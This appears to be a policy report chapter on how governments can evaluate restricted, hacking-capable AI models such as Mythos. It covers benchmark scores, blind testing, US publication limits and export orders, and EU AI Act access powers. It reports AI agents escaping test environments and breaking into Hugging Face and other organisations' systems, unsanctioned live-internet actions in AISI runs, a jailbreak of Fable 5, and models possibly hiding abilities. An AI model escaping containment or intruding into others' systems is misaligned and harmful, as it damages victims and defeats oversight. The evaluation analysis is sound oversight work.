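CAISI does not appear to have published a separate report on Mythos Preview. Its scores for the model are in an appendix to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese open-weight model, with Mythos Preview included for comparison. CAISI ran two hacking benchmarks. In ExploitBench, a model receives 41 patched flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, along with the patches, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can from each flaw. CTF-Archive is CAISI's own set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag exercises.

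| Model | ExploitBench, academics' table | ExploitBench, CAISI | CTF-Archive, CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 62% | 57.2% ± 1.1 | 65.6% ± 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 34% | 40.7% ± 1.1 | 70.5% ± 2.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | | 38.1% ± 1.1 | 48.4% ± 3.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | | 21.4% ± 0.9 | 39.3% ± 2.9 |

The first column shows the average scores from The Decoder's article, 9.90 and 5.51 out of 16, as percentages. Both ExploitBench columns come from the variant with automatic prompts. CAISI's margins are standard errors, so a 95 per cent interval is about twice as wide.

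CAISI's run supports the academics' ranking, but Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 shrinks from 27 to 16.5 points. CAISI rewrote the benchmark to run on Inspect, AISI's testing toolkit, and this may explain part of the change. It also switched off the companies' external filters, but not the refusals the models had learned in training. On CTF-Archive, GPT-5.5 scored higher, by a margin small enough to be chance.

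CAISI's error margins for ExploitBench are probably too narrow. Treating 16 capabilities, on 41 flaws, in three runs, as 1,968 independent tests would give an error of 1.1 points. The tests aren't independent, because a model that gets stuck early in an exploit also fails the later stages. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is still credible, since two groups found it when they ran the benchmark, but both used the same 41 flaws in a single program. The lead is smaller on ExploitGym, which covers many programs. Mosk quotes figures showing that Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws on that benchmark and GPT-5.5 exploited 120.

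These results help with a dispute that Epoch AI took up in June. Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and had launched without leading to a catastrophe. They were right about the capture-the-flag exercises and the first version's result on AISI's network, but Anthropic was right that Mythos Preview was better at building exploits, which was the company's main worry. Any one of these tests is misleading on its own. Mosk, for example, quotes CAISI's ExploitBench scores as evidence that Mythos Preview was far ahead, but leaves out the CTF-Archive scores in the same table.

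AISI and CAISI answered most of the questions a supervisor should ask, though not all:

| Question | AISI, April and May | CAISI, July |
|---|---|---|
| Version | First version, then a later snapshot | "Mythos Preview", snapshot not stated |
| Safeguards | Not stated | External filters off, trained refusals left in |
| Budget per attempt | 2.5 or 50 million tokens; 100 million on networks | 300 messages on ExploitBench; 1 million tokens, weighted by type, on CTF-Archive |
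| Runs | 5 per exercise, 10 per network | Not stated |
| Human help | Model directed to attack, then worked autonomously | Automatic prompts on ExploitBench |
| Targets | Exercises and two undefended networks | 41 browser flaws and 285 exercises |
| Funding | UK government | US government |
| Developer's right to edit | Not stated | Not stated |

A supervisor can partly check CAISI's work without access to Mythos. CAISI checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores before trusting its GLM-5.2 results. The supervisor can check CAISI in the same way by running GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, because the benchmark is public and anyone can download the model. If it also gets about 21 per cent, it has good reason to think that CAISI ran the benchmark properly, which makes the 57 per cent for Mythos Preview more credible. An exact match is unlikely, because CAISI's own scores differ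 by several points from those in the academics' table.

### A blind challenge

So far the supervisor has had to accept whatever tests the other body chose. It could instead write its own questions and have a trusted party with access ask the model. No agency is known to have done exactly this with Mythos, so the following example is only an illustration.

1. The supervisor takes a program that has never been public and plants 20 flaws in it, of several kinds and degrees of difficulty.
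2. It writes down where each flaw is and how an attacker could trigger it, and gives the trusted party a hash of this answer sheet. The hash later proves that the supervisor didn't change the answers.
3. Both sides agree on the model version, the safeguards, the budget and a maximum number of reports.
4. The trusted party runs the model and returns every report, with full logs.
5. The supervisor compares the reports with the answer sheet and reveals the sheet to the trusted party.

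If the model finds 14 of the 20, its success rate is 70 per cent, with a Wilson interval of about 48 to 85 per cent. The supervisor can reasonably conclude that the model finds roughly half or more of such flaws, but can't tell whether its performance is good or excellent. The interval also applies only to flaws like the planted ones. Real flaws often result from misunderstandings between programmers over many years, and an engineer who has a week to plant 20 may produce flaws that are easier to find.

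The limit on reports prevents the model from scoring well by flagging everything. The supervisor should also examine the reports counted as wrong, because the program may have contained real flaws that nobody knew about.

The score is more informative when compared with that of a model the supervisor can run itself. Suppose an open-weight model finds nine of the same 20 flaws, and the restricted model finds those nine and five more. The intervals around the two scores overlap, but the supervisor can also compare the models flaw by flaw. If the models were equally good, all five differences would favor the same model only one time in 16. This suggests that the restricted model is better, but the evidence is weaker than most scientists would accept.

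The easiest way to spoil the challenge is to coach the model. If the supervisor hands over only the files that contain flaws, most of the search is already done, as the FreeBSD tests showed. Telling the model that there are exactly 20 flaws also helps it, because it can keep looking until it reaches that number. The developer shouldn't see the program beforehand, since it could train the model on the code or tailor the model's instructions to it.

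Human help is harder to notice. A skilled employee of the trusted party might discard the model's poor reports, rephrase a vague one or point the model at a suspicious function, perhaps without meaning to cheat. The score would then measure the employee and the model together. To prevent editing, an automatic system could send each report to the supervisor as soon as the model writes it. The logs should include every instruction the model received, and the supervisor could send an observer to watch the run.

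Someone could also use a different model from the one agreed on, deliberately or by accident. The trusted party may be unable to rule this out, because it usually sends its requests to the company's computers and receives only text back. CAISI tested the Anthropic and OpenAI models through such cloud services. The service might pass a blocked request to a weaker model, or the developer might have replaced the agreed version since. The supervisor can ask the developer for a signed record of which version answered each request. It can also mix in a few tasks on which the agreed version has known results, though this would catch only a large difference.

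A challenge like this works only once, because running it puts the code on other people's computers, and a later model may have learned from it. Any public test has the same problem. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI argues that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, learning the test rather than the skill. The supervisor therefore has to prepare new flaws for each new model. It also needs the developer's consent, unless the trusted party's agreement already allows tests on behalf of others.

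### When an ally stops publishing

All this assumes that the trusted party is allowed to share what it finds. In the United States that became less certain on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. According to a letter of 26 June from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), the order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the hacking ability of advanced models, and the director of the NSA would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

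A week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while the administration put the order into effect, though CAISI would keep testing internally. The report, which Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays, relied on unnamed sources. A White House spokeswoman's reply to the newspaper neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. In his letter, Senator Ted Budd asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

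CAISI did publish two reports in July, one on GLM-5.2 and one, with UK AISI, on Kimi K3, but both were about Chinese models that anyone could download and test. This is consistent with an instruction to withhold results on American models, though two reports are too few to prove it. The senator praised CAISI for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones. A foreign supervisor should expect a government to be more willing to publish results that suit its own industry, even when those results are correct.

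By autumn the pause looked less temporary. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (8 November) reports that the centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. Two former officials told AP anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics feared the administration might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

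The wider American testing scheme is also secret. Under the June order, companies may voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its release. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the companies nor the government must publish the results or even say who took part. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that favours limited government, objected in August that outsiders would have to take the word of the White House and the companies and could not check it through independent research.

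Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since developers could train their models on a test they had seen. But the government could safely publish a success rate and the number of runs behind it, as Anthropic could for its own tests.

An allied government may still receive secret results through intelligence channels, but it usually can't pass them on without the consent of the government that supplied them. Without that consent, the intelligence service would know what the model can do, but the hospital regulator and the hospitals would not. Before relying on such a channel, a supervisor should find out which conclusions it may repeat to the firms it supervises, and in what words.

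Late publication can do as much damage as secrecy. AISI published its first results six days after the Mythos announcement. CAISI's scores became public only in July, after Anthropic had released Mythos 5. The scores were still useful for settling the dispute over Anthropic's April claims, but a supervisor waiting for them would have had nothing from CAISI during the months when it most needed advice.

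### Shared tests and national tests

There are good reasons to let a few institutes test on behalf of many countries. Very few people can build a realistic 32-step attack or judge whether an exploit really works, and AI companies compete to hire them. If 20 governments each recruited a team, most of the teams would be weak, and all would pay for much the same tests. Each additional body with access is also another place where someone could steal the model's exploits or misuse its abilities. Developers are likely to accept one or two careful testers more readily than 20.

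Britain has begun to share its methods. In May AISI announced an agreement with the Australian AI Safety Institute to work together on evaluation practice and share research findings. In June AISI published parts of the software behind its tests. CAISI's use of the Inspect toolkit makes its results easier to compare with AISI's, but an error in the toolkit could affect both.

That risk is the first reason for a national test. Two institutes that work separately can catch each other's mistakes, and their agreement counts as evidence, which it wouldn't if one had just repeated the other's result. AISI and CAISI, for example, used different exercises and both found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, though AISI found a longer lag on its simulated network.

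Countries also have different systems to protect. AISI has no particular reason to test a model on the software that runs Portugal's tax office or South Korea's banks. A foreign tester might run such a test as a favour, but the country would have to hand over the code and a list of its weaknesses. A government that only receives conclusions from others may also lose the ability to tell a good test from a bad one.

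A trusted tester can also lose its access. ITPro reported that this happened to AISI with Mythos 5.1, and every country that had planned to rely on the institute's results lost that source at the same time. Relying on two testers helps only if they don't depend on the same government's permission.

Most countries cannot build a full national copy of AISI, and relying completely on one ally is unwise. A small team could still do much of the important work. It could maintain a private set of flaws in nationally important kinds of software, test whether each model it can use finds them, and ask an ally to run the same test on the others. The team would know enough to question the ally's results, but it would still need the ally to agree each time and the developer to allow it.

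## Obtaining access by law or agreement

A supervisor that wants to run a restricted model itself can ask the developer for access, join the developer's access programme, or use legal powers to demand information first and then the model. The first two routes require the developer's agreement, and the third requires a law such as the European Union's AI Act. The developer's home government can block access by any of these routes.

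### Asking the developer

Britain's AISI tests models by voluntary agreement, so a developer that withholds a model faces no fine. For most of 2026 this worked better than the EU's legal powers. AISI published results on Mythos Preview in April, while the EU's AI Office still had no confirmed access to any restricted model in November, three months after its enforcement powers began. But AISI had no legal remedy when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without involving it.

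The American arrangements are formally voluntary too. CAISI tests models under agreements with the developers, and President Trump's June executive order lets companies choose whether to submit a model before release. But the US government can also restrict a developer's exports, as it did ten days after Trump signed the order. An American company therefore has more reason to cooperate with CAISI than with a foreign institute.

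The European Commission also began by asking for access. Its officials met Anthropic on 15 April and received "certain information" but no access to the model, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*. In early May, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, the company declined to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and representatives of ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told a parliamentary committee on 6 May that her office's talks with Anthropic had not led to access.

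OpenAI took advantage of this. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led its talks with the Commission, wrote that month to offer a model that could find and exploit vulnerabilities. He said the aim was to make sure Europe's institutions, utilities and important infrastructure were "properly defended". The company also began contacting member states. Neither side appears to have published detailed terms. Osborne described access for defence, which doesn't necessarily include the right to test the model's limits or publish the results. Rivalry between developers can help a supervisor get a model quickly, but tests of OpenAI's model can provide only indirect evidence of what Anthropic's can do.

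### Joining an access programme

ENISA's route to access was Project Glasswing. Commission representatives travelled to San Francisco in May to negotiate ENISA's membership, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. The article also cites a *Financial Times* report that the two sides were still discussing how much access Anthropic would get to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos.

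A restricted model normally runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. An agency that wants to check its own software has to send the code to those computers, and the model's answers describe weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet. To search a live network, the model also needs permission to enter it. Anthropic monitored Mythos Preview for misuse, and this kind of monitoring could also show the company where a customer is vulnerable.

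An agency could avoid much of the problem by testing the model only on public code or on programs written for the test, but it would then lose the chance to repair its own systems. Neither ENISA nor Anthropic appears to have published the final terms of their agreement.

*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argued that an EU that must ask permission to see the threat is "not shaping the ecosystem but queuing for it". The criticism is fair, particularly since membership gave ENISA no right to the next version. But negotiation did get ENISA access to Mythos 5, a restricted model, and it isn't clear that the AI Act would have.

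### Demanding information or the model under the AI Act

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and be built into other companies' products. The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, published in April, the law firm CMS had little doubt that Mythos belonged in this group, because the Act's preamble mentions offensive hacking.

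The European Commission enforces these rules through the AI Office and has had the power to do so since 2 August 2026. It publishes the current text of the four main provisions, *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*, on its website.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request the provider's documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance | The request gives its legal basis, purpose, deadline and the possible fines |
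| 92 | Evaluate a model and request access through an API (a connection for other programs) or other technical means, including source code | The AI Office consults the member states' AI Board; it is either checking compliance after an insufficient answer under Article 91, or investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request changes, or ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate; a request to reduce a systemic risk requires serious concern after an evaluation |
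| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently and has had a chance to respond |

When the AI Office checks whether a provider complies with the Act, it must send questions before it asks for access to a model, but it doesn't have to when it investigates a systemic risk. It can also act without an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first.

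Refusing access is itself grounds for a fine. The maximum is 15 million euros or 3% of the company's turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million. CMS compares this with California's law on advanced models, which caps fines at one million dollars per violation.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It lets the Commission request every level of access that the developer's own employees have. That can include the model's weights, the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change its state while it runs. The provider must remove technical limits that would materially impede the evaluation.

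The Commission can also require the company to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as needed to keep the evaluation confidential. An evaluation under Article 92 could therefore give the Commission protection that ENISA had to negotiate.

These powers have limits. The access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so a provider could argue that a test through an API doesn't require the weights. Article 92 mentions source code but not weights, which might give the provider another argument in court. The Commission sets the deadline for access in each case, and the provider can ask for more time.

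Finding outside evaluators may be difficult too. When the Commission appoints an expert, it has to consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. Many people who know how to test these models have worked for the companies that make them. A past contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but the company can object to anyone it considers unsuitable.

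The Commission also needs secure test environments, and it was building its own in September, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until they are ready, taking a copy of the weights would create a serious risk of theft, so remote access would probably be better.

In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage and prima facie evidence that the provider has broken the Act. An unjustified refusal to give access would presumably count as a breach. A developer might challenge this power because it appears in the procedural rules but not in any of the four articles.

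### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that explains how companies can meet their duties under the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. According to CMS, signatories must complete a full assessment of systemic risks two weeks before they place a model on the EU market, and may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable.

The Code also applies before a model is released. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes the Code's requirement that companies assess risks throughout a model's life and continue developing or using it only if the risks are acceptable. Signatories also write a Model Report describing how they have used the model and expect to use it, including to build or test other models.

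Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told ECO that companies have to bring in outside experts to test very capable models and monitor them after release. A report to the AI Office under the Code can describe how the experts tested the model, but it doesn't allow the office to repeat the test.

In April the Commission used the Code to claim some authority over Mythos. PYMNTS quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that Anthropic's commitments included assessing and reducing risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". That describes the company's promises reasonably well, but they don't by themselves let the Commission demand a model that the company has never offered in Europe, because that power comes from the Act.

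### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, less than a month after its powers began. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two sets. In the first, the office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. In the second, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) describes such requests as a step before a possible formal investigation.

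The security questions followed two disclosures. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on the ExploitGym benchmark got onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. According to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, both companies had informed the Commission before they made the incidents public.

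The Commission did not at first name the companies it had questioned, but Virkkunen later confirmed that they included OpenAI and Anthropic. She also said that a company's warnings about its own system might be marketing, but that a company shouldn't put a system on the market if it considers it very dangerous (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

By early November both companies had answered the first questions and the AI Office was studying the replies. In a second set of questions, the office asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were responsible. The Commission had not announced any breach of the Act, and it doesn't appear to have used Article 92 to demand access to a model.

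It makes sense for the office to start by asking the companies questions if it doesn't yet know what happened. Their logs are the best source on an escape in July, which a new test in November would not reproduce. Questions are much less useful for finding out how well a model hacks. Virkkunen said the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, so even an honest answer may be incomplete.

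### Does a restricted model count as being on the EU market?

The European Commission applies the rules to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The Act, as reproduced on SpringLex, defines this as first making a model available on the EU market, and the definition sets no minimum number of customers. A developer that supplies a model only to American companies probably hasn't placed it on the EU market, but one that supplies it to five German banks as a commercial service probably has, even if nobody else in Europe can buy it.

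Anthropic was close to the second position in April. PYMNTS, citing AFP, reported that the first companies in Project Glasswing were all American. CMS was unsure whether the Act applied. The Act also covers some cases in which people in the EU use an AI system's output, and CMS wondered whether this would include a model that nobody in Europe could use but that was used to hack software there. But this rule concerns AI systems, while Articles 91 and 92 concern models.

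CMS thought Anthropic could probably also rely on an exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, according to the text on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website. CMS thought Project Glasswing probably did not count as such testing, but this is debatable because the partners were using Mythos Preview to find thousands of flaws in products that people already relied on. The research argument became even weaker for Mythos 5 in August, when Anthropic began offering that model through a commercial code-scanning product.

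The AI Office may find it easier to seek access to Fable 5, the public model. If Anthropic offers Fable 5 in the EU, the office could request the same level of access that Anthropic's employees have, without the filters applied to customers. It could then learn most of what it wants to know about Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model, without proving that Mythos 5 is on the market. Anthropic might reply that the two are separate models under the Act, and there is no public sign that the Commission has tried this approach. It would not have worked in April, because Mythos Preview had no public version.

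A model that only the developer's own staff use is a harder case. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Pistillo of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests advanced models, says it is an open question whether the Act applies to internal use. He notes that the Act applies when a provider puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". It might therefore cover a developer whose staff use an internal system in an EU office.

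The Act's text gives this view less support for models. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* shows. If an unreleased model falls outside that definition, the AI Office can't use Article 92 to evaluate it.

Pistillo argues that internal use should trigger the Act unless the model's sole purpose is scientific research and development. On this reading, which Apollo Research also summarises on its website, the exemption for testing ends when a model is first deployed, inside or outside the company. The argument is persuasive for a model that a company uses every day in its legal or personnel department. It is less certain for one that only helps researchers build the next model, because the company could call that research. The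 Act's preamble, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product, so the company's purpose would matter.

According to a Commission official, the Act would also apply to an unreleased model if it left its test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case, but the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports this view and predicts legal disputes over it. Other lawyers think the Act doesn't cover models still in testing.

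The official's reading makes sense as policy, since an attack harms its victims whether or not the model was on sale. It is harder to support from the text, which ties the duties to placing a model on the market and doesn't mention the damage a model causes. The Commission could argue that a model attacking a real company is being tested in real-world conditions, but it isn't clear that an accidental escape counts as a test.

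OpenAI and Anthropic sell models in the EU, so the AI Office can certainly ask how they test and monitor those models. It is less clear whether the office can demand access to the unreleased models involved in the incidents, and no court appears to have decided this.

Officials have described the Commission's power over Mythos differently. In May Regnier promised that the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed" access once its powers began. Sioli said that Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction in August if it wanted to operate in the EU, but she spoke of the company's duties "if and when" it released Mythos to the general public. The law may therefore give the AI Office the least power over the models that developers consider too dangerous to sell in Europe.

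### The June export order

Even a clear right under the AI Act would not guarantee access to an American model, as the June order against Anthropic showed. The US Department of Commerce did not publish the order, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from Anthropic. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes it as an export-control order that cited national security authorities.

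American export law can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, which would explain why the licensing rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order applied only to foreigners, and Anthropic complied by shutting the models down completely, though some accounts, including the one from CEPS, describe the order itself as a worldwide shutdown.

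The stated reason was a jailbreak, a way of wording prompts to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic re-released Fable 5 on 1 July with additional filters.

The order never directly conflicted with Article 92, because the AI Office could not demand access to a model until August. If the US government issued it again now, a developer could receive an EU request for access and an American order not to grant it. The developer might commit a crime in the United States by complying with the request, or be fined in the EU for refusing. The Commission could take the conflict into account, since a fine requires intent or negligence and must be proportionate. It might also struggle to justify fining a company for following its own government's order.

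The Commission could still try to keep the model out of the EU, but that would not help it test the model, and it would have little effect if the US government had already cut off European customers. The Commission might be able to get round a nationality rule by appointing American experts to run the evaluation in the United States. The July rules don't exclude this, but the US government might treat the experts' report to the Commission as another export. A complete shutdown, such as the one in June, would leave the experts with nothing to test.

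### The case for American control and the allies' reply

The American security argument starts from the danger of the models. A model that can write working exploits is useful to attackers as well as defenders, and a government can't take back an exploit once someone has it. If someone finds a way around the safeguards in a public product, attackers anywhere can use it. The home government may also be the only one able to act within hours, because the developer and its computers are largely in its territory.

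This argument justifies stopping a model whose safeguards have failed. It is a less convincing reason to stop only foreigners from using it, because an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak.

The German Marshall Fund reports that within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts signed an open letter calling on the US government to lift the restrictions. Prominent critics said the decision had backfired by pushing allies away and weakening their common defence. Attackers could keep using other models while European defenders lost two of the best tools for finding flaws.

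The German Marshall Fund adds that leading Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. If so, the case for restricting Mythos 5 is stronger than the case for restricting Fable 5. But Washington still has little security reason to keep Mythos 5 from a foreign agency unless it expects that agency to lose control of the model or use it against American interests.

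The think tank proposes a transatlantic working group to settle export disputes before one side cuts off access. It considers the existing international export-control groups too slow because they have many members and decide by consensus. It also notes that American AI depends on chips and machinery from allies such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which gives those allies bargaining power. A working group would be most useful to supervisors if its members agreed in advance that official testers would keep their access under an export order, since testers would most need to check the government's reasons while such an order was in force.

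## Designing the test once access is granted

An agency may have access to a restricted model for only a few weeks, and a newer version may replace it before the tests end. The agency should therefore do most of the work before access begins, when it can decide what question the tests should answer, build the test software and find people to check the results.

### The question and the version

A health ministry could test whether the model can find serious flaws in hospitals' patient-record software without expert help, and how much each flaw costs to find. "How good is this model at hacking?" is too broad to test. The ministry should also write down in advance which result would change its advice. For example, it might decide to demand faster updates if the model finds a quarter of the flaws. If it waits until the results are in, it will be tempted to pick the most striking comparison.

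The agency then has to confirm which model it is testing, using the signed records and known tasks described for the blind challenge. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a developer can change a model so much in the last weeks before release that the evaluators' version differs from the one customers get. The agency should ask the developer to freeze one version for the test and keep it available afterwards so that another team can repeat the work.

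### Three levels of access

The EU's Code of Practice tells its signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't say what that means. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access. At the lowest, black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the outputs. They also get a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse requests, so even this level offers much more than an ordinary customer account. At the higher levels they can fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) and see its activations (the numbers it computes internally).

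| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Prompts and outputs, the model's written reasoning, a helpful-only version, filters on or off | System prompt, available tools, list of safeguards, short statements about the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Basic assurance; finds the obvious abilities and weaknesses |
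| AL2 (grey-box) | Also fine-tuning, the probability of each output word, the filters' responses | Also detailed descriptions of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days | A more reliable estimate of the model's full ability and of gaps in its safeguards |
| AL3 (white-box) | Also full access to activations and filters, and training towards the evaluator's own objective | Also full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | The most accurate estimate, with a better chance of noticing hidden abilities |

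The 20 business days come from the Code, which treats that as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. Developers have often allowed much less. For example, outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with less than about three weeks usually can't design new tests or repeat those that went wrong. They knew of no company that had allowed more than 20 days, and of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. However, they relied on public information, and private agreements may be more generous.

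The paper recommends AL2 for models with a large jump in ability and AL3 for a step change, which would put Mythos Preview above AL1, but it doesn't say which level a test of vulnerability-finding needs. AL1 is probably enough to show that a model can find flaws, because reviewers can check each reported flaw in the code without knowing the model's internals. AL2 is better for estimating the most the model could do, since fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompts miss. AL3 would mainly help an agency that suspects the model of hiding its ability.

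Deeper access also creates more risk for the developer. Evaluators who see the model's word probabilities can work out details of its design, and a leaked fine-tuning method could help someone remove the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage the risks of AL2 with existing measures, such as keeping the model on their own computers and giving evaluators temporary accounts.

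### Testing with safeguards off and on

An agency that tests a model with its safeguards on is measuring the product that customers get, which may be far less capable than the underlying model. Suppose a model could always complete a 32-step attack on a network, but its filters had a 5 per cent chance of stopping it at each step. It would finish only 0.95³², or about 19 per cent, of its runs. An agency that counted the blocked runs as failures would badly underestimate what the model could do if someone got past the filters.

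To turn off the safeguards for a tester, the developer has to disable the filters and also supply the helpful-only version of the model, because disabling the filters doesn't remove the refusals that come from training. CAISI left the trained refusals in place when it tested Mythos Preview, which may have lowered the model's scores.

A developer may not want to hand over a version that refuses nothing. Charnock and colleagues answer that the Code already requires signatories to give outside evaluators who monitor models after release the versions with the fewest safeguards. They think sharing such versions before release carries similar risks.

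If the agency also wants to judge the safeguards, it should run the same tasks on the product and report both scores. The difference shows how much the safeguards blocked in that test. Measuring how well they would hold up against someone who spent weeks trying to get round them requires a separate test.

### Private targets

Leaked test problems make a model look better than it is. For example, a test might have 100 flaws, 20 of which were in the model's training data along with their solutions. If the model can find 40 per cent of unfamiliar flaws and reproduces all 20 leaked solutions, it will score 52 per cent, and the agency will overstate its ability by 12 percentage points. A model with internet access can also look up answers during the test.

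The agency therefore needs private targets. It can plant flaws, as in the blind challenge, and ask software makers for real ones they have repaired but not yet disclosed. It should also include some sound code, because the FreeBSD tests showed that a model can flag the repaired version of a function as readily as the flawed one. It can add a few public problems of similar difficulty for comparison, since a much higher score on those would suggest that the model has memorized them.

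The testers will need to try out prompts and tools, and should use a separate set of practice targets for this. If they adjust the prompts until the model does well on the real targets, the score will partly reflect the testers' knowledge of the answers.

### Budget and number of runs

A single success proves that the model can do something, but a failure proves much less. If the model's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails n independent runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

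1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten runs this gives about 26 per cent. (The Wilson interval gave 28 per cent for Opus 4.6's ten failures on AISI's network because it is two-sided and approximate.) The table also shows what each limit would mean for an attacker who could make 20 attempts.

| Runs, all failures | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts at that limit |
|---|---|---|
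| 10 | 26% | Over 99% |
| 20 | 14% | 95% |
| 29 | Just under 10% | 87% |
| 59 | Just under 5% | 64% |
| 299 | Just under 1% | 18% |

An agency needs 59 runs without a success to bring the limit below 5 per cent. Each run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. At that price, 59 runs would cost about $5,000 and 299 runs about $25,000. Most agencies could afford either for one important question, but not for dozens.

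Even after 59 failures, a patient attacker may still succeed with the same model. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview a thousand times on OpenBSD. If a model finds a particular flaw on average once in a thousand runs, an attacker who makes a thousand runs has a 63 per cent chance of finding it, while an agency that makes 59 has a 94 per cent chance of missing it.

The agency also has to choose runs that match its question. Fifty-nine failures on one mail server provide a lot of evidence about that server but very little about others. To learn how the model does on hospital software in general, the agency should spread its runs over many programs.

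A token limit can also hide a model's ability, as it probably did when Mythos Preview ran out of tokens on AISI's network. An agency can record how far the model has got at 10, 30 and 100 million tokens. If the results are still improving at the end, the final score is only a minimum estimate of the model's ability.

Better tools and instructions may matter more than either. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's runs and found it in all three of Vidoc's. If the method had made no difference, the chance of all three successes being in Vidoc's runs would have been one in 165. The companies' tests may have differed in other ways, but the tools and instructions are the most likely explanation. An agency that has tried only one prompt should not report a failure as a limit of the model.

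### Keeping the test contained

A model that is good at hacking may not stay inside the test. In July 2026, models in AISI's runs took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The Hugging Face break-in that month also began in a test. If this can happen to AISI and the developers, a new tester shouldn't assume that telling the model to stay within bounds will be enough.

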